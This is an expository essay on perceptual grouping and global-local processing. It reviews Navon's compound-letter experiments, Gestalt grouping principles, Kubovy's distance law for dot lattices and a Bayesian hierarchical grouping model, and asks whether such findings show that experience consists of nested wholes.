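# Global-local perception and perceptual grouping as evidence that experience is made of nested wholes

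## What it means for experience to be nested, and what behaviour can show

A compound figure is a large shape or letter made of smaller ones. In the usual example, small S's are arranged to form a large H. Psychologists have used such figures since the 1970s to study how people see parts and wholes, a question they inherited from the Gestalt school of the early twentieth century. The Gestalt psychologists held that experience itself consists of part–whole structures (Wagemans, Feldman and colleagues, 2012, *A Century of Gestalt Psychology in Visual Perception*). It is hard to tell whether experience has this structure, or only the pictures people look at and the unconscious processing behind their responses.

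In the figure, the large H is a whole and each small S is a part of it. The H is the global level, and the S's are the local level. Each S is also a whole, whose parts are an upper and a lower curve. Wholes are nested when their parts are themselves wholes with parts, as a face contains an eye and the eye contains a pupil. Nesting therefore requires three levels (H, S and curve), although the figure is best known for the first two.

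In *Primacy of Wholistic Processing and Global/Local Paradigm*, a review of research on compound figures, Kimchi (1992) points out that the small S's are not parts of the large H in the way that a nose is part of a face. The H's parts are its two uprights and crossbar. The S's make up the H without having separate roles in its design, so it would still be an H if every S were replaced with a dot, but not if the crossbar were removed.

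### Metzinger's constraint

The idea that experience must be nested comes from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger. In *Précis* (2005), a summary of his book *Being No One*, he sets out conditions that a representation has to meet before its content counts as conscious, and he calls one of them convolved holism. "Convolved" is his word for nested, with smaller things enclosed in larger ones. "Holism" means that these things are wholes, so describing the aspects of an experience as isolated members of a set leaves out how they belong together. For Metzinger, a perceived object is a whole, and so is the self that a person experiences. A landscape takes in many objects and the relations between them, and everything a person experiences belongs to one global whole. The nested-holism requirement that follows from this condition is that a system's experience, or its model of the world, must be organized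 into nested wholes.

Metzinger sets three minimum conditions for being conscious, which do not include nested holism. The content must be available to many of the system's capacities at once, as part of a single model of the world; it must appear as happening now; and the system must be unable to recognize the model as a model. A system that met only these three would experience the presence of one unified world with no internal structure. The fourth condition, convolved, or nested, holism, divides that world into objects and scenes. So a creature or a machine that lacked nested holism might still, on this account, have a very plain kind of experience, though Metzinger suspects that no real system is conscious in such a minimal way. Wiese (2018) concludes in *Toward a Mature Science of Consciousness* that there can be different types of consciousness, since only some of the features Metzinger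 describes are necessary.

In *Experienced Wholeness*, Wiese (2017) names Metzinger's idea as a precursor of his own view that people experience many wholes at once, many of them nested. He adds that some wholes are weaker than others. A group of objects is an experienced whole, but a weaker one than each object in it. On his account, a whole is stronger the more one regularity allows the perceiver to predict several of its features at once. The compound figure fits this account fairly well. Someone who knows that the large letter is an H can predict where the small S's are but not that they are S's, so the H should be a weaker whole than each S.

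"Nested experience" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a person experiences things as nested, or that the experience itself has smaller experiences as parts. *Perceptual Experiences and their Parts* defends the idea that experiences have parts against William James, John Searle and Michael Tye, whom it groups together as "unified field" theorists. A unified-field theorist seemingly could still agree that people see an H made of S's. Experiments on perception provide evidence about what people experience, but hardly any about whether the experience itself has parts, so "nested" here refers to what people experience.

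### Global properties and holistic properties

Researchers often use "global" and "holistic" interchangeably, as Kimchi (2003) notes, and her 1992 review tries to separate the two terms. How global a property is depends on its place in a hierarchy. The roundness of a face is more global than the roundness of an eye because the face contains the eye. A property is holistic when it depends on how parts are related and belongs to no part alone. For example, a square is closed, but none of its sides is. A round face differs from a round eye in being larger, but it would be odd to say that closure differs from a vertical line in that way.

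The confusion matters because the global level of a compound figure is always the larger one. Kimchi cites an experiment by David Navon and Joel Norman in which relative size was a major cause of the faster responses to the large shape. A quick response to the H may therefore show that people perceive large things early, but it is little evidence of how they perceive relations among parts.

To study a holistic property, an experimenter has to compare it with the parts it depends on. James Pomerantz and his co-workers did this with brackets, and found that people can tell () from )) more easily than they can tell ( from ) alone. The added bracket is the same in both pairs, so it can't distinguish them by itself, but it forms a closed shape with one partner and a pair of parallel curves with the other. Wagemans and colleagues describe a stronger case, in which people searched for the odd one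 out among diagonal lines. Adding the same L-shaped corner to every diagonal turned the lines into arrows and triangles and made people more than twice as fast, although extra context of this kind normally slows a search. When the experimenters shifted the pieces slightly, the benefit vanished.

People do not perceive every relation among the parts of a whole. The ratio of the left pupil's width to the mouth's, for example, is a property of the face and not of either feature, but Wagemans and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone attends to it. Experiments are needed to find out which holistic properties matter to perception.

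### From the figure to the experience

An argument that starts with a compound figure and ends with a conclusion about experience goes through four steps:

1. The stimulus has levels: there is a large H on the page, and there are small S's.
2. The viewer's perceptual processing registers both levels.
3. The viewer's percept (the organized result of that processing, which guides judgement and action) contains the H, the S's and the relation between them.
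4. The viewer experiences that relation.

Any of these can be true while the next is false. A figure has its levels even when nobody is looking at it, so drawing it with levels doesn't establish how people process it or what they perceive. Kimchi and Stephen Palmer showed this for perception in a series of studies that used patterns such as a triangle made of triangles and varied how many small shapes went into the large one. People treated the small shapes as parts of the whole when they were few and relatively large, but as texture, like the weave of a cloth, when they were many and small. The change came at about seven elements, give or take two, in both adults and children as young as three. People also preferred the description "triangles arranged to form a triangle" for few elements and "a triangle made of triangles" for many.

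This complicates the example of the H made of S's, which usually has well over seven S's. Viewers may see the S's only as the texture of the H, in which case they see one whole and its material rather than one whole inside another. The result doesn't prove that they always see it this way. When Kimchi and Palmer told people to sort many-element patterns by the shape of the elements rather than by texture, the large and small shapes began to interfere with each other. This suggests that whether viewers treat the small shapes as shapes or as texture depends partly on the task.

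Navon found in 1977 that, roughly, when viewers have to name the small letters in a large H made of S's, the H slows the answer "S". The delay is good evidence about processing, because the visual system must have registered the H even though the task was to ignore it, but it is much weaker evidence about the percept. A device could produce the same delay with one channel for coarse shapes and another for fine ones, each passing the name of a letter to whatever chooses the response. The response would come late when the names disagreed, but nothing in the device would represent the S's as making up the H. The delay in people may arise in a similar way, since some of the researchers Kimchi reviews, including Jeff Miller, attributed the large letter's advantage to decisions and response selection rather than to the extraction of shapes.

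In a harder test, the viewer would have to tell an H made of S's from an S made of H's. Both figures contain the same two letters, so a device that only listed "H" and "S" would fail. Passing requires level binding, which means representing which letter is at which level. But level binding doesn't quite show that the viewer sees the small letters as parts of the large one. Someone who saw a large H beside a cluster of small S's could also report correctly that the large letter was H and the small ones were S. To show that a percept includes the relation "made of", an experimenter has to change the composition of the display while keeping the letters and their sizes the same, and see whether the viewer notices.

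The obvious evidence about experience is what people say, and under ordinary conditions they say they see an H made of S's. Navon (1977), in *Forest Before Trees*, remarks that nobody looking at such a figure normally could miss either level. But in one of his experiments, the figures appeared briefly while people listened for spoken letters, and only three participants noticed the small letters. The others said afterwards that the figures might have been made of dots or blocks. Their visual systems may never have identified the small letters, or may have identified them without the letters reaching experience, or the participants may have experienced the letters for a moment and then forgotten them. The reports are consistent with all three possibilities. So is the finding that the small letters had no measurable effect on responses, because a system can register something that makes no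 difference to the task.

Some theory has to connect behaviour with experience before any of this counts as evidence for the last step. Metzinger, for example, proposes that conscious content is available for attention and the control of action, and often for thought and speech. If he is right, a person who can attend to the S's as parts of the H, describe them so and act on the description has at least one of the marks of experiencing them that way. But availability is only one of his conditions, and researchers measure it in several ways that don't always agree. Wiese takes this disagreement, which the philosopher Elizabeth Irvine had pointed out, as a reason to doubt that the measures all pick out the same phenomenon. Most people would infer experience from behaviour without much worry in healthy adults who can describe what they see. For an infant, an animal or a machine, the inference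 is much less secure and depends mostly on the connecting theory.

One can also argue from experience to processing. In *Structure constancy*, Green (2015) observes that an object seems to keep the same structure of parts through certain changes in its geometry. A hand closing into a fist would be an example. He argues that the visual representation underlying this experience must represent the parts explicitly. The argument is attractive because it addresses the percept without relying on reaction times. But it assumes that people experience the part structure, and a reader who doubts that they experience more than the changing outline will want independent evidence.

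### Three claims about wholes

Writers on Gestalt perception often conflate three claims: that wholes come before their parts, that wholes are more than their parts, and that wholes contain smaller wholes.

"Wholes come first" is a claim about time. Navon proposed that the perceptual system starts with a scene's global structure and then decomposes it into local detail. This hypothesis, called global precedence, competes with the older view that perception assembles objects from elementary sensations. Kimchi stresses that it concerns how a percept develops and implies nothing about what stands out in the finished percept. A viewer who recognized the H first and a viewer who recognized the S's first could end up with the same percept, nested or not. A large blob that the system always registered first but never divided into parts would not be a case of nesting.

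The slogan "wholes are more than their parts" is about what kind of thing a whole is. Kurt Koffka, one of the founders of the Gestalt school, thought it inaccurate and preferred to call the whole "something else than the sum of its parts". A melody is the classic example, and the pair of brackets is a simpler one, because it has a closure that neither curve has. But the pair has only one level of parts. Each bracket is a plain curve, and the experiment gives no reason to think that people see it as a whole with parts of its own. The pair's closure is therefore good evidence that a whole can have a property its parts lack, but it isn't evidence of nesting.

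Only the claim that "wholes contain wholes" describes nesting. It depends on the Gestalt claim for its idea of a whole, since Metzinger would not accept a set of sets as an example. It adds that one thing has two roles in the same percept. The S must be both a letter with its own shape and a part of the H. Evidence that people see the H, see it sooner, or can name the S when asked does not show whether they see the S in both roles. Even a successful test of whether they see the S as part of the H would show only one step of nesting, from the H to the S. An experiment with two levels cannot vary whether the curves of the S are also there, as parts of a part.

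## What observers report: Gestalt grouping from demonstrations to measurement

From the start, Gestalt psychologists used the most direct way to find out whether people see wholes, which is to ask them. They used the answers against an older school, structuralism. Structuralists such as Edward Titchener held that the mind builds percepts out of simple sensations, and that past experience determines which sensations it joins. On this view, a person sees four lines as a square because they have seen lines arranged that way before. Max Wertheimer and other Gestalt psychologists replied that people easily see shapes that are new to them, and that matching every point of light on the retina to something in memory would take far too long. They concluded that the visual system first organizes its input into units, and that memory contributes only afterwards.

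That conclusion was too strong. Peterson and Kimchi point out in *Perceptual Organization in Vision* (2013) that showing people can group things without help from memory doesn't show that they always do. In an experiment by Kimchi and Hadad, people saw a Hebrew letter briefly and then judged whether two other letters were the same. The first letter sped up the judgement if it resembled the other two. When Kimchi and Hadad broke the first letter into separate pieces, an upright letter still helped after a short exposure, but an upside-down one helped only after a longer exposure. The pieces and gaps were the same either way up, so familiarity with upright letters must have helped people put the pieces together.

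Structuralists did not deny that adults see squares, but they disagreed with the Gestalt psychologists about where such wholes come from. Who was right about memory matters little for the question of nested experience, because wholes of either origin might or might not contain smaller wholes.

### The grouping principles

In 1923, Wertheimer set out principles for predicting which things people see as belonging together. Most of them are easy to picture with a row of evenly spaced black dots:

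- Proximity: if one of the gaps is wider than the rest, people see two groups of dots, one on either side of it.
- Similarity: if the spacing is even but the first three dots are blue and the others green, people see a blue group and a green group.
- Common fate: if some of the dots start to drift upward while others drift downward, the dots that share a direction form a group.
- Good continuation: where two curved rows of dots cross, people see two smooth curves rather than two bent ones that touch at the corner.
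- Closure: four separate lines that nearly enclose a space look like the outline of a single shape.

Later psychologists added more grouping principles. Stephen Palmer described the principle of common region in 1992: an oval drawn around two dots makes them look like a pair, even if all the dots are equally spaced. A line between two dots also pairs them, by the principle of connectedness, and makes them look something like a dumbbell. Palmer and Irvin Rock argued in 1994 that all other grouping starts from connected regions of uniform colour. Peterson and Kimchi cite evidence against this. Other properties, such as whether separate pieces line up, seem to matter at least as much in the initial organization.

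The principles predict which elements go together, but not what shape the resulting group will have. Grouping therefore involves two steps: clustering, which puts elements together, and shape formation, which gives the group a shape. Razpurker-Apfeld and Kimchi found that the two take different amounts of time. They briefly showed people a grid of dots in two shades, then tested whether it affected the viewers' next response. When the shades divided the grid into columns or rows, 40 milliseconds of exposure was enough to produce an effect. When the dots of one shade made up a square or a cross, the exposure had to be much longer, although similarity was the only cue in both cases. Seeing an H made of S's depends on shape formation, because clustering alone would only group the S's together.

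### How a whole can change its parts

Gestalt psychologists also made a stronger claim, that how a part looks depends on the whole it belongs to. The best-known demonstration, a figure by Gaetano Kanizsa, has three black disks, each missing a wedge, placed so that the missing wedges form the corners of a triangle. Most people see a white triangle lying on top of three complete disks. They also see the triangle's sides continue between the disks, where the paper has no line or change of shade. Psychologists call these sides illusory contours.

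The whole changes the parts in two ways here. A disk with a missing wedge looks damaged by itself, but in the figure it looks complete and partly covered. The straight edges of the wedge, which would otherwise belong to the disk, become a corner of the triangle. The figure also removes one of the doubts that compound figures raise. A report of a large H made of S's could simply reflect the stimulus, because the H is on the page. There is no complete triangle on the page in Kanizsa's figure, so the organization must come from the viewer. However, the figure is not a case of nesting, because the triangle covers the disks rather than containing them, and its own parts are plain edges.

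Experimenters have found similar effects in tasks with right and wrong answers. Weisstein and Harris flashed one of four diagonal lines so briefly that people could barely see it. People identified the line more accurately when it was part of a drawing that looked like a solid object than when the surrounding lines made a flat pattern. Another example is the quick search for arrows and triangles described earlier, which James Pomerantz and his colleagues called the configural superiority effect.

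In *Relative Dominance of Holistic and Component Properties in the Perceptual Organization of Visual Objects*, Kimchi cautions that this result may show only that some pairs of stimuli differ more than others. An open figure and a closed one may simply be easier to tell apart than two slanted lines, just as red and green are easier to tell apart than two shades of red.

Kimchi dealt with the objection by first measuring how easily people could tell the parts apart. Of a horizontal line, a vertical line and two opposite diagonals, the two diagonals were the hardest pair to distinguish. She then combined such lines into four figures: a square and a plus sign from horizontal and vertical lines, and a diamond and an X from diagonals. The hardest figures to tell apart were the square and the diamond, which are both closed, and the plus and the X, which are both crossings. The figures in each pair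 share a holistic property but are made of different lines. If people had relied on the lines, they should have found it easy to tell the square from the diamond and harder to tell the diamond from the X, which is made of the same diagonals. People also told the square from the plus as easily as they told the square from the X.

A diamond is a tilted square, so the similarity might have been due to rotation. But Kimchi and Bloch found the same pattern with curved lines combined into figures that were not rotations of one another. This is good evidence that relations among parts can matter more than the parts themselves. When closure and crossing didn't help with a task, people could still use the lines to answer, but they took longer. We would expect this if the percept contained both the figure and its lines, although people could also have recovered the lines afterwards by looking for them.

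### From demonstrations to a distance law

The grouping principles hold only when everything else is equal, which is seldom the case. If the dots in a grid are closer together vertically than horizontally, but each row has its own colour, proximity favours columns and similarity favours rows. Wertheimer's principles don't predict which grouping people will see. *On the Lawfulness of Grouping by Proximity* (Kubovy, Holcombe and Wagemans, 1998) reports that Julian Hochberg thought the Gestalt research program failed for this reason.

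Hochberg's own solution was to have people adjust the spacing of a grid until they were equally likely to see rows and columns. This shows where two grouping principles balance, but not how much stronger one is than the other at other spacings. In 1961, Oyama measured that relative strength by showing people a rectangular grid for two minutes and having them press one key while they saw rows and another while they saw columns. The ratio of the two times depended in a regular way on the ratio of the grid's horizontal and vertical spacing.

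Kubovy and Wagemans (1995), in *Grouping by Proximity and Multistability in Dot Lattices*, showed seven observers dot lattices, which are regular grids of dots that can be slanted as well as square. Observers saw each lattice for only 300 milliseconds instead of taking a long look. Each lattice appeared through a round window and at a random rotation, so that neither the frame nor the vertical could favour one grouping. Four circles then appeared, each with a line across it at a different angle, and the observer picked the line that matched the direction of the strips of dots they had seen.

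The law that fits these choices uses only distances. Let *a* be the shortest distance between neighbouring dots, and *v* the distance between neighbours along some other direction. The chance of seeing strips in that other direction, relative to the chance of seeing them along *a*, is

p(v) / p(a) = e^(−α(v/a − 1))

The constant α measures how steeply grouping weakens with distance. Kubovy and colleagues give 6.6 as a representative value for their observers.

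For example, the dots in a rectangular lattice might be 10 millimetres apart along the rows and 12 millimetres apart along the columns. The ratio v/a for columns is then 1.2, so people are e^(−6.6 × 0.2), or about 0.27, times as likely to see columns as rows. Along each diagonal the dots are about 15.6 millimetres apart, so people are about 0.02 times as likely to see that diagonal as rows. The four probabilities must add up to 1, so dividing each figure by their total (1 + 0.27 + 0.02 + 0.02) gives about 76% for rows, 20% for columns and 2% for each diagonal. In a square lattice, rows and columns would get 47% each, so increasing the column spacing by a fifth makes people nearly four times as likely to see rows as columns.

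The law accounted for 92% to 99% of the variation in how often each observer saw strips along the shortest distance. It did much worse for the longest diagonal, which observers hardly ever chose. Because the formula contains only the ratio of distances, it predicts that enlarging or shrinking the whole lattice will not change the grouping. Kubovy and colleagues confirmed this with lattices of three densities. The exact form of the curve is less certain. Peterson and Kimchi cite other studies in which grouping followed a power law, which is nearly indistinguishable from the exponential over the distances Kubovy's group tested.

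Lattices differ in symmetry (a hexagonal one has six mirror lines through each dot and a rectangular one has two), but these differences had almost no effect on grouping once the formula accounted for distance. A Gestalt psychologist would expect such properties of the whole to matter. Kubovy and colleagues nevertheless warn against concluding that the whole is irrelevant. The possible groupings of a lattice are all sets of parallel strips, so none is simpler than the others. And people always see the entire lattice organized in one direction, never rows in one corner and columns in another, which distances between neighbours do not explain.

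Once researchers had measured the strength of each principle, they could also test how two principles work together. In *The whole is equal to the sum of its parts* (2008), Berg and Kubovy combined proximity with similarity in brightness and found that the joint effect was the sum of the separate ones. The title inverts the Gestalt slogan, but the result conflicts little with it, because what adds up is the strength of two influences on grouping. Nobody has shown that a triangle's closure is a sum of properties of its sides.

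### How the question shapes the report

In the dot-lattice task, people choose the answer that matches how the lattice looked, so the data bear on experience more directly than reaction times do. But an observer who saw three levels, with the lattice made of rows and the rows made of dots, would pick the same horizontal line as one who had only an impression of horizontal streaks. Like most grouping tasks, this one therefore shows only that people see one layer of groups.

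What people know beforehand also affects what they report. Rock and his colleagues studied figures that can flip between two interpretations. People who didn't know about the flipping reported it on about a third of presentations, and informed people reported about twenty times as many reversals. Oyama's observers, who had one key for rows and another for columns, could easily have guessed that he expected them to see both. It is hard to tell whether such knowledge changes only what people say or also what they see, because someone who knows that a second interpretation exists may look for it and find it.

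People also make mistakes in reporting what they saw. Kubovy and colleagues showed three observers dot lattices in which one direction was by far the strongest, and asked them to choose between that direction, a wrong one and "neither". The observers sometimes chose the wrong direction, more often when its angle was close to the right one. Since nobody claims to see strips along these wrong directions, the observers had presumably seen one thing and picked another. The researchers corrected their main data for these errors. The correction seems reasonable, but it relies on the experimenters knowing better than the observer what the observer saw. That is easy with dots and would be much harder with a rich scene.

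Indirect tests avoid some of these problems. Palmer and Beck showed people a row of circles and squares that alternated except for one adjacent pair of the same shape. People had to say whether the repeated shape was a circle or a square, and they were faster when both copies fell within one group than when they fell in neighbouring groups. This held whether proximity, colour, common region or connectedness created the groups. Nobody had to mention groups, and every answer was right or wrong. Expectations still affected the results. In an earlier study, the same researchers told people how often the repeat would fall within a group, and the advantage grew as that proportion rose from 25% to 75%. Indirect tests are also a less direct measure of experience, because grouping can influence performance when people report little or no awareness of it.

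### Groups made of groups

Kubovy and colleagues came closest to testing for nested groups in their last experiment. They took ordinary lattices and shifted every other dot along its row, so that the dots formed pairs, with a narrow gap inside each pair and a wide gap between pairs. Eighteen students then chose between two directions, along the pairs (rows) or across them (columns).

If people treated each dot in a row separately, their choice between rows and columns should depend on how the average gap in the row compares with the column spacing. If they first grouped the dots into pairs and then treated each pair as a unit, it should depend on the wide gap between pairs instead. The ratio of the wide gap to the column spacing explained 92.4% of the variation in people's choices, and how tightly the dots were paired added only 0.3%. When the wide gap equalled the column spacing, people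 chose rows and columns about equally often. The researchers concluded that the distance law holds even for elements formed by grouping. Kubovy had already described grouping as a hierarchical process in *Gestalt laws of grouping revisited and quantified* (1997).

If the conclusion is right, each pair is both a whole made of dots and a part of a row or column, as nesting requires. But the researchers inferred the pairs from the distances and did not ask the students about them. A simpler explanation is that a row may be only as strong as its widest gap allows. A visual system that followed this rule would produce the same numbers without forming any pairs.

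People's descriptions are more informative in this case than their choices. Kubovy and colleagues mention that some people describe one of these patterns as pairs of columns, and others as columns of dot-pairs. Both descriptions have three levels, but in the first the dots form columns that are grouped into pairs, and in the second they form pairs that are grouped into columns. When people can only choose between rows and columns, both are recorded as "columns". An experimenter could ask people which of these two groupings they see, and vary the spacing to favour one or the other. Answers that followed the spacing would be much better evidence of nesting.

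Nesting also has to extend downward, from an object to its parts. Palmer and Rock proposed that vision starts with whole connected objects, then divides them into parts and collects them into groups. Earlier, in 1977, Palmer studied which line segments in a figure make up a good part of it. This idea matters because a figure has far more combinations of lines than anyone sees as parts. In a simple drawing of a house, the four lines of the door form a natural part, but one line of the door and one of the roof do not. A list of every possible combination would also have levels, but it would not describe how the house looks.

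Later researchers measured the goodness of parts in outline shapes. Cohen and Singh showed people a random shape with several protruding parts, then showed one part alone and asked where in the shape it had been. People were more accurate when the part stuck out further relative to its base. They saw the whole shape before they knew which part they would be asked about, so they must have kept some information about several parts. But each question concerned only one part, and no part had parts of its own.

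### A model that builds a tree of groups

*Bayesian Hierarchical Grouping* (Froyen, Feldman and Singh, 2015) describes a computer model that combines the work on dots with the work on parts. The model treats grouping as an inference about causes. It assumes that an unknown number of objects produced the dots in an image, and it infers which object produced which dots. An "object" is a curve with dots scattered along it or at some distance to either side, so the same definition covers a line of dots and the outline of a limb. The model also assumes that short, fairly straight curves are more likely than long, winding ones.

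The procedure builds a tree from the bottom up:

1. Each dot starts as a group of its own.
2. The algorithm considers merging each pair of neighbouring groups.
3. For each pair, it compares the hypothesis that one object produced all the dots with the hypothesis that two or more objects did. To save time, it considers only the ways of dividing the dots that fit the merges already made.
4. It merges the pair most likely to have come from one object, and records the merge as a branch of the tree.
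5. It repeats the last three steps until all the dots belong to one tree.
6. It cuts the tree at each level. Every cut gives a different grouping of the dots, and the algorithm calculates how probable each grouping is.

For the comparison in step 3, let *h* be the probability, before looking at how well the dots fit, that the two groups share a source. Let *S* be how likely the dots are if one object produced them, and *T* how likely they are given the two existing trees, taken separately. The probability that they came from one object is then

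hS / (hS + (1 − h)T)

If *h* is one half and the dots are three times as likely under a single source, this comes to 0.75. In the last step, more objects fit the dots more closely, but the model favours groupings with few objects, so an additional object has to improve the fit enough to outweigh that preference.

Several Gestalt principles follow from these assumptions without being written into the model. Dots that are close together or lie along a smooth line are more likely to share a source because the model assigns higher probability to short, straight curves. Froyen and colleagues show that with one way of penalizing length, the model reproduces the distance law for rows and columns.

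Froyen and colleagues also compared the model with people's judgements. Feldman had earlier shown people patterns of six dots and asked whether they saw one curve or two. The model's probabilities explained about two thirds of the variation in people's answers across 343 patterns. For Cohen and Singh's shapes, Froyen and colleagues measured how much more probable a grouping became when it treated the part as separate. This explained about 41% of the variation in accuracy. The model sometimes fails, however. Its penalty on length made it divide one long line of dots in two, although the line looks continuous.

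The tree itself is weak evidence that people see nested wholes, because the algorithm always joins everything into one tree and would do so even for dots scattered at random. Only comparison with human judgements can show that a particular branch corresponds to something people see. Each judgement in these experiments concerned a single division, either whether there was one curve or two, or whether a shape included a certain part.

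The cuts in the tree also differ from levels of experience. In the model, "one curve" and "two curves" are rival explanations of the same dots, so when one becomes more probable, the other becomes less so. In nested experience, both levels would have to be present together, as when a person sees an arm as one thing and also as an upper arm and a forearm. The tree stores both descriptions, and Froyen and colleagues present it as a description of a shape at several levels, but the probabilities indicate which single level describes the image best. To predict nested experience, the model would need a further rule for when people see two levels at once.

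### Wiese's regularities

Wiese uses Gestalt ideas to explain experience itself, treating his account of wholes as a generalization of common fate. When several dots drift together, their shared motion lets the viewer predict where each will be next. He thinks that people experience such regularities at many scales of space and time, and that this is why many wholes are nested. In a flock of birds, for example, one regularity would connect the wings and body of each bird, and another would connect the birds to one another.

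The account works well for Kanizsa's figure. A white triangle in front of the disks would explain the position and direction of all six straight edges. Without the triangle, the wedges would line up only by coincidence. So the triangle should be a strong whole even though most of its outline is missing, and for most viewers it is. Wiese also allows attention to affect how strong a whole is, and some evidence supports this. Freeman, Sagi and Driver found that people detected a faint patch more easily when it lay between two brighter patches in line with it, but only if they were attending to those two patches for another task.

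Dot lattices are harder to explain on this account. In the lattice with spacings of 10 and 12 millimetres, both the rows and the columns are perfectly regular. A viewer who knows the spacing can predict the next dot in a column as surely as in a row, yet people see rows nearly four times as often as columns. Predictability alone therefore can't explain which whole they see. Wiese could reply that perceivers expect things close together to belong together, and so rely more on regularities over short distances. That is plausible, and roughly what Froyen and colleagues build into their model with the penalty on length. But much of the explanation then depends on this expectation, which needs separate support.

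Wiese's claim that wholes can be stronger or weaker is also difficult to test with lattices. The percentages measure how often observers report a grouping, not how strong it is. A row that observers report on 76% of trials may look just as unified on each of those trials as a row they report on 99%.

A study by Shibata, Kawachi and Gyoba comes closer to what Wiese needs. They used an illusion in which a motionless object briefly vanishes from awareness against a moving pattern. The objects were a solid square and an outline square around it, and people reported whether the two vanished together or separately. Squares separated by a narrow gap vanished together whatever else the experimenters changed. With a wider gap, they were more likely to vanish together if the outer square was more nearly closed. With a still wider gap, they were more likely to do so if they had the same orientation.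 The effect of orientation is the kind of evidence that would support Wiese, since a shared orientation lets a viewer predict the tilt of one square from the other. But it appeared only when the squares were far apart, so distance mattered more here too. And with just two squares, the experiment could show that they formed a group, but not that the group was part of a larger one.

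## Reaction times to large letters made of small letters

In most grouping tasks, experimenters ask people about one layer of groups. A compound letter has two levels that people can name separately, so experimenters can ask about either one and compare how quickly and accurately people answer.

Navon used letters at both levels so that both would have the same shapes and knowing one letter would not help people guess the other. Earlier studies had found that people recognize wholes before details, but the wholes in those studies were often more familiar than the details, or easier to guess. In one of his own studies, people briefly saw a clock with Greek letters for numbers and arms in sleeves for hands. Everyone identified the clock, and nobody could reliably recognize the details, but a few features are enough to guess that something is a clock.

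### Navon's four experiments

The first experiment used ordinary letters to check an indirect way of measuring what people perceive. Eight students heard a voice say "H" or "S" and pressed a key to show which it was, while an H, an S or a rectangle sometimes flashed on a screen. They took longer to respond when the flashed letter conflicted with the spoken one. A letter people see can therefore slow their response to a letter they hear, even when the task doesn't require them to identify what they see.

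In the second experiment, Navon replaced the ordinary letters with compound ones. The large letter interfered with responses to the voice, and the small letters had no measurable effect. To check whether the small letters were just too small to matter, he also flashed one by itself at the same size. It affected responses about as much as a larger letter did, so size alone can't explain why it had no effect as part of a compound letter. But participants had no reason to attend to the small letters, so the experiment shows only what people ignore when they don't need it.

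The third experiment, which is the best known, removed the voice and told people which level to attend to. Fourteen students saw each figure for 40 milliseconds (ms) in one of the four quadrants of the screen, followed by a square of dots that masked it. They identified the large letter in one half of the session and the small letters in the other. The level they were supposed to ignore could show the same letter (consistent), the other letter (conflicting) or a rectangle (neutral). The mean response times were:

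| | Neutral | Consistent | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attending to the small letters | 573 ms | 581 ms | 664 ms |
| Attending to the large letter | 462 ms | 471 ms | 477 ms |
| Difference | 111 ms | 110 ms | 187 ms |

The global advantage is the difference between the first two rows. The neutral column gives the cleanest estimate, 111 ms, because the figure contains no second letter to interfere.

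Comparing the columns shows global interference. A conflicting large letter slowed responses to the small letters by 91 ms compared with a rectangle (664 − 573). Conflicting small letters slowed responses to the large letter by only 15 ms (477 − 462), which was not statistically significant. The large letter therefore interfered 76 ms more than the small letters did. The 187 ms difference in the last column is the sum of this extra interference and the 111 ms advantage for the large letter. A matching letter at the other level didn't speed up responses.

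When attending to the small letters, all fourteen people were slower with a conflicting large letter than with a matching one. When attending to the large letter, only eight were slower with conflicting small letters. Navon concluded that people can ignore the small letters but cannot skip the large one, and that processing the global level is a necessary stage of perception. The second conclusion goes further than the data, which show that people processed the large letter when they were trying not to, but not that they had to do so before they could identify the small ones.

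In the fourth experiment, sixteen people compared patterns of small squares instead of letters. Each pattern had nine squares, arranged in three clusters of three. The squares in each cluster formed a triangle pointing up, down, left or right, and the three clusters formed a larger triangle pointing in one of the same four directions. Two patterns could differ in the direction of the large triangle or of the small ones. Navon adjusted the exposure for each person so that they would get about 70% to 80% of answers right.

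When the patterns appeared one after the other, people detected 88% of the global differences and 72% of the local ones. When both appeared at once, they detected 80% and 54%. Global and local differences came in random order, so a general readiness to answer "different" would have raised both figures. Size again did not explain the result, because people were more accurate with a single cluster shown alone than with the large triangle in the full pattern. People also reported global differences faster than local ones when the patterns appeared one after the other (935 ms against 1,126 ms), but response times differed little when the patterns appeared together.

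These patterns are closer to nested wholes than the letters are, since each cluster is a whole made of squares and also part of the large triangle. But the squares never changed, so this experiment, like the others, tested only two levels.

### An advantage is not a precedence

Global advantage is a finding, and global precedence is one hypothesis that would explain it. Kimchi stresses the distinction because researchers often took the advantage as proof of precedence. Before pressing a key, a person has to register the figure, recognize the letter, decide on an answer and select a key. Any of these steps could take longer for the small letters, and only some of these delays would involve the order in which the percept develops. Even if global precedence is true, it implies nothing about which level stands out in the finished percept.

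Navon designed the fourth experiment to test more directly how the percept develops. If a mask interrupts processing, people should make more mistakes about whichever level takes longer to process, and they made more about the local level. He acknowledged that a mask may not stop processing completely, but the result still supports precedence better than the response times do, because people were under less pressure to answer quickly and no letter at the other level conflicted with the correct answer.

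Researchers soon found that the visual system starts processing one level before it finishes the other. Jeff Miller had people search for a target letter that could appear as the large letter, as the small letters, or as both. They responded faster to a large target than to small ones, but fastest when the target appeared at both levels. Lamb and Robertson (1988), in *The processing of hierarchical stimuli*, point out that the small letters could have helped only if information about them was available before people had decided about the large one.

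Navon adopted a weaker version of the hypothesis in *The forest revisited* (1981). He proposed that, other things being equal, global structure becomes available earlier than local features, but local processing need not wait until global processing has ended. He also reported another experiment, in which people saw compound letters for 150 ms and had to respond to a tone as well. They were slower to identify the small letters than the large one, and made more errors with the tone while doing so, apparently because the small letters required more attention. The effects were weaker than in some of the earlier work, as one would expect if longer exposures give local processing time to catch up.

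### What weakens or reverses the advantage

The size of the figure can reverse the advantage. Size is measured by visual angle, the share of the field of view that something takes up, and one degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. Navon's original figures took up at most about 5.5 degrees. In *The order of visual processing*, Kinchla and Wolfe (1979) used compound letters from 4.8 to 22.1 degrees tall. Three students heard the name of a target letter, saw a figure for 100 ms, and answered whether the target was present at either level.

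With the smallest figures, the students took an average of 456 ms to find the target when it was the large letter and 565 ms when it was the small ones. With the largest figures, they took 567 ms for the large letter and 468 ms for the small ones. The advantage switched from the large letter to the small ones somewhere between 6 and 9 degrees of visual angle. The large letters were not too big to see properly, since even the biggest was smaller than a sheet of typing paper held at arm's length and the students made almost no errors.

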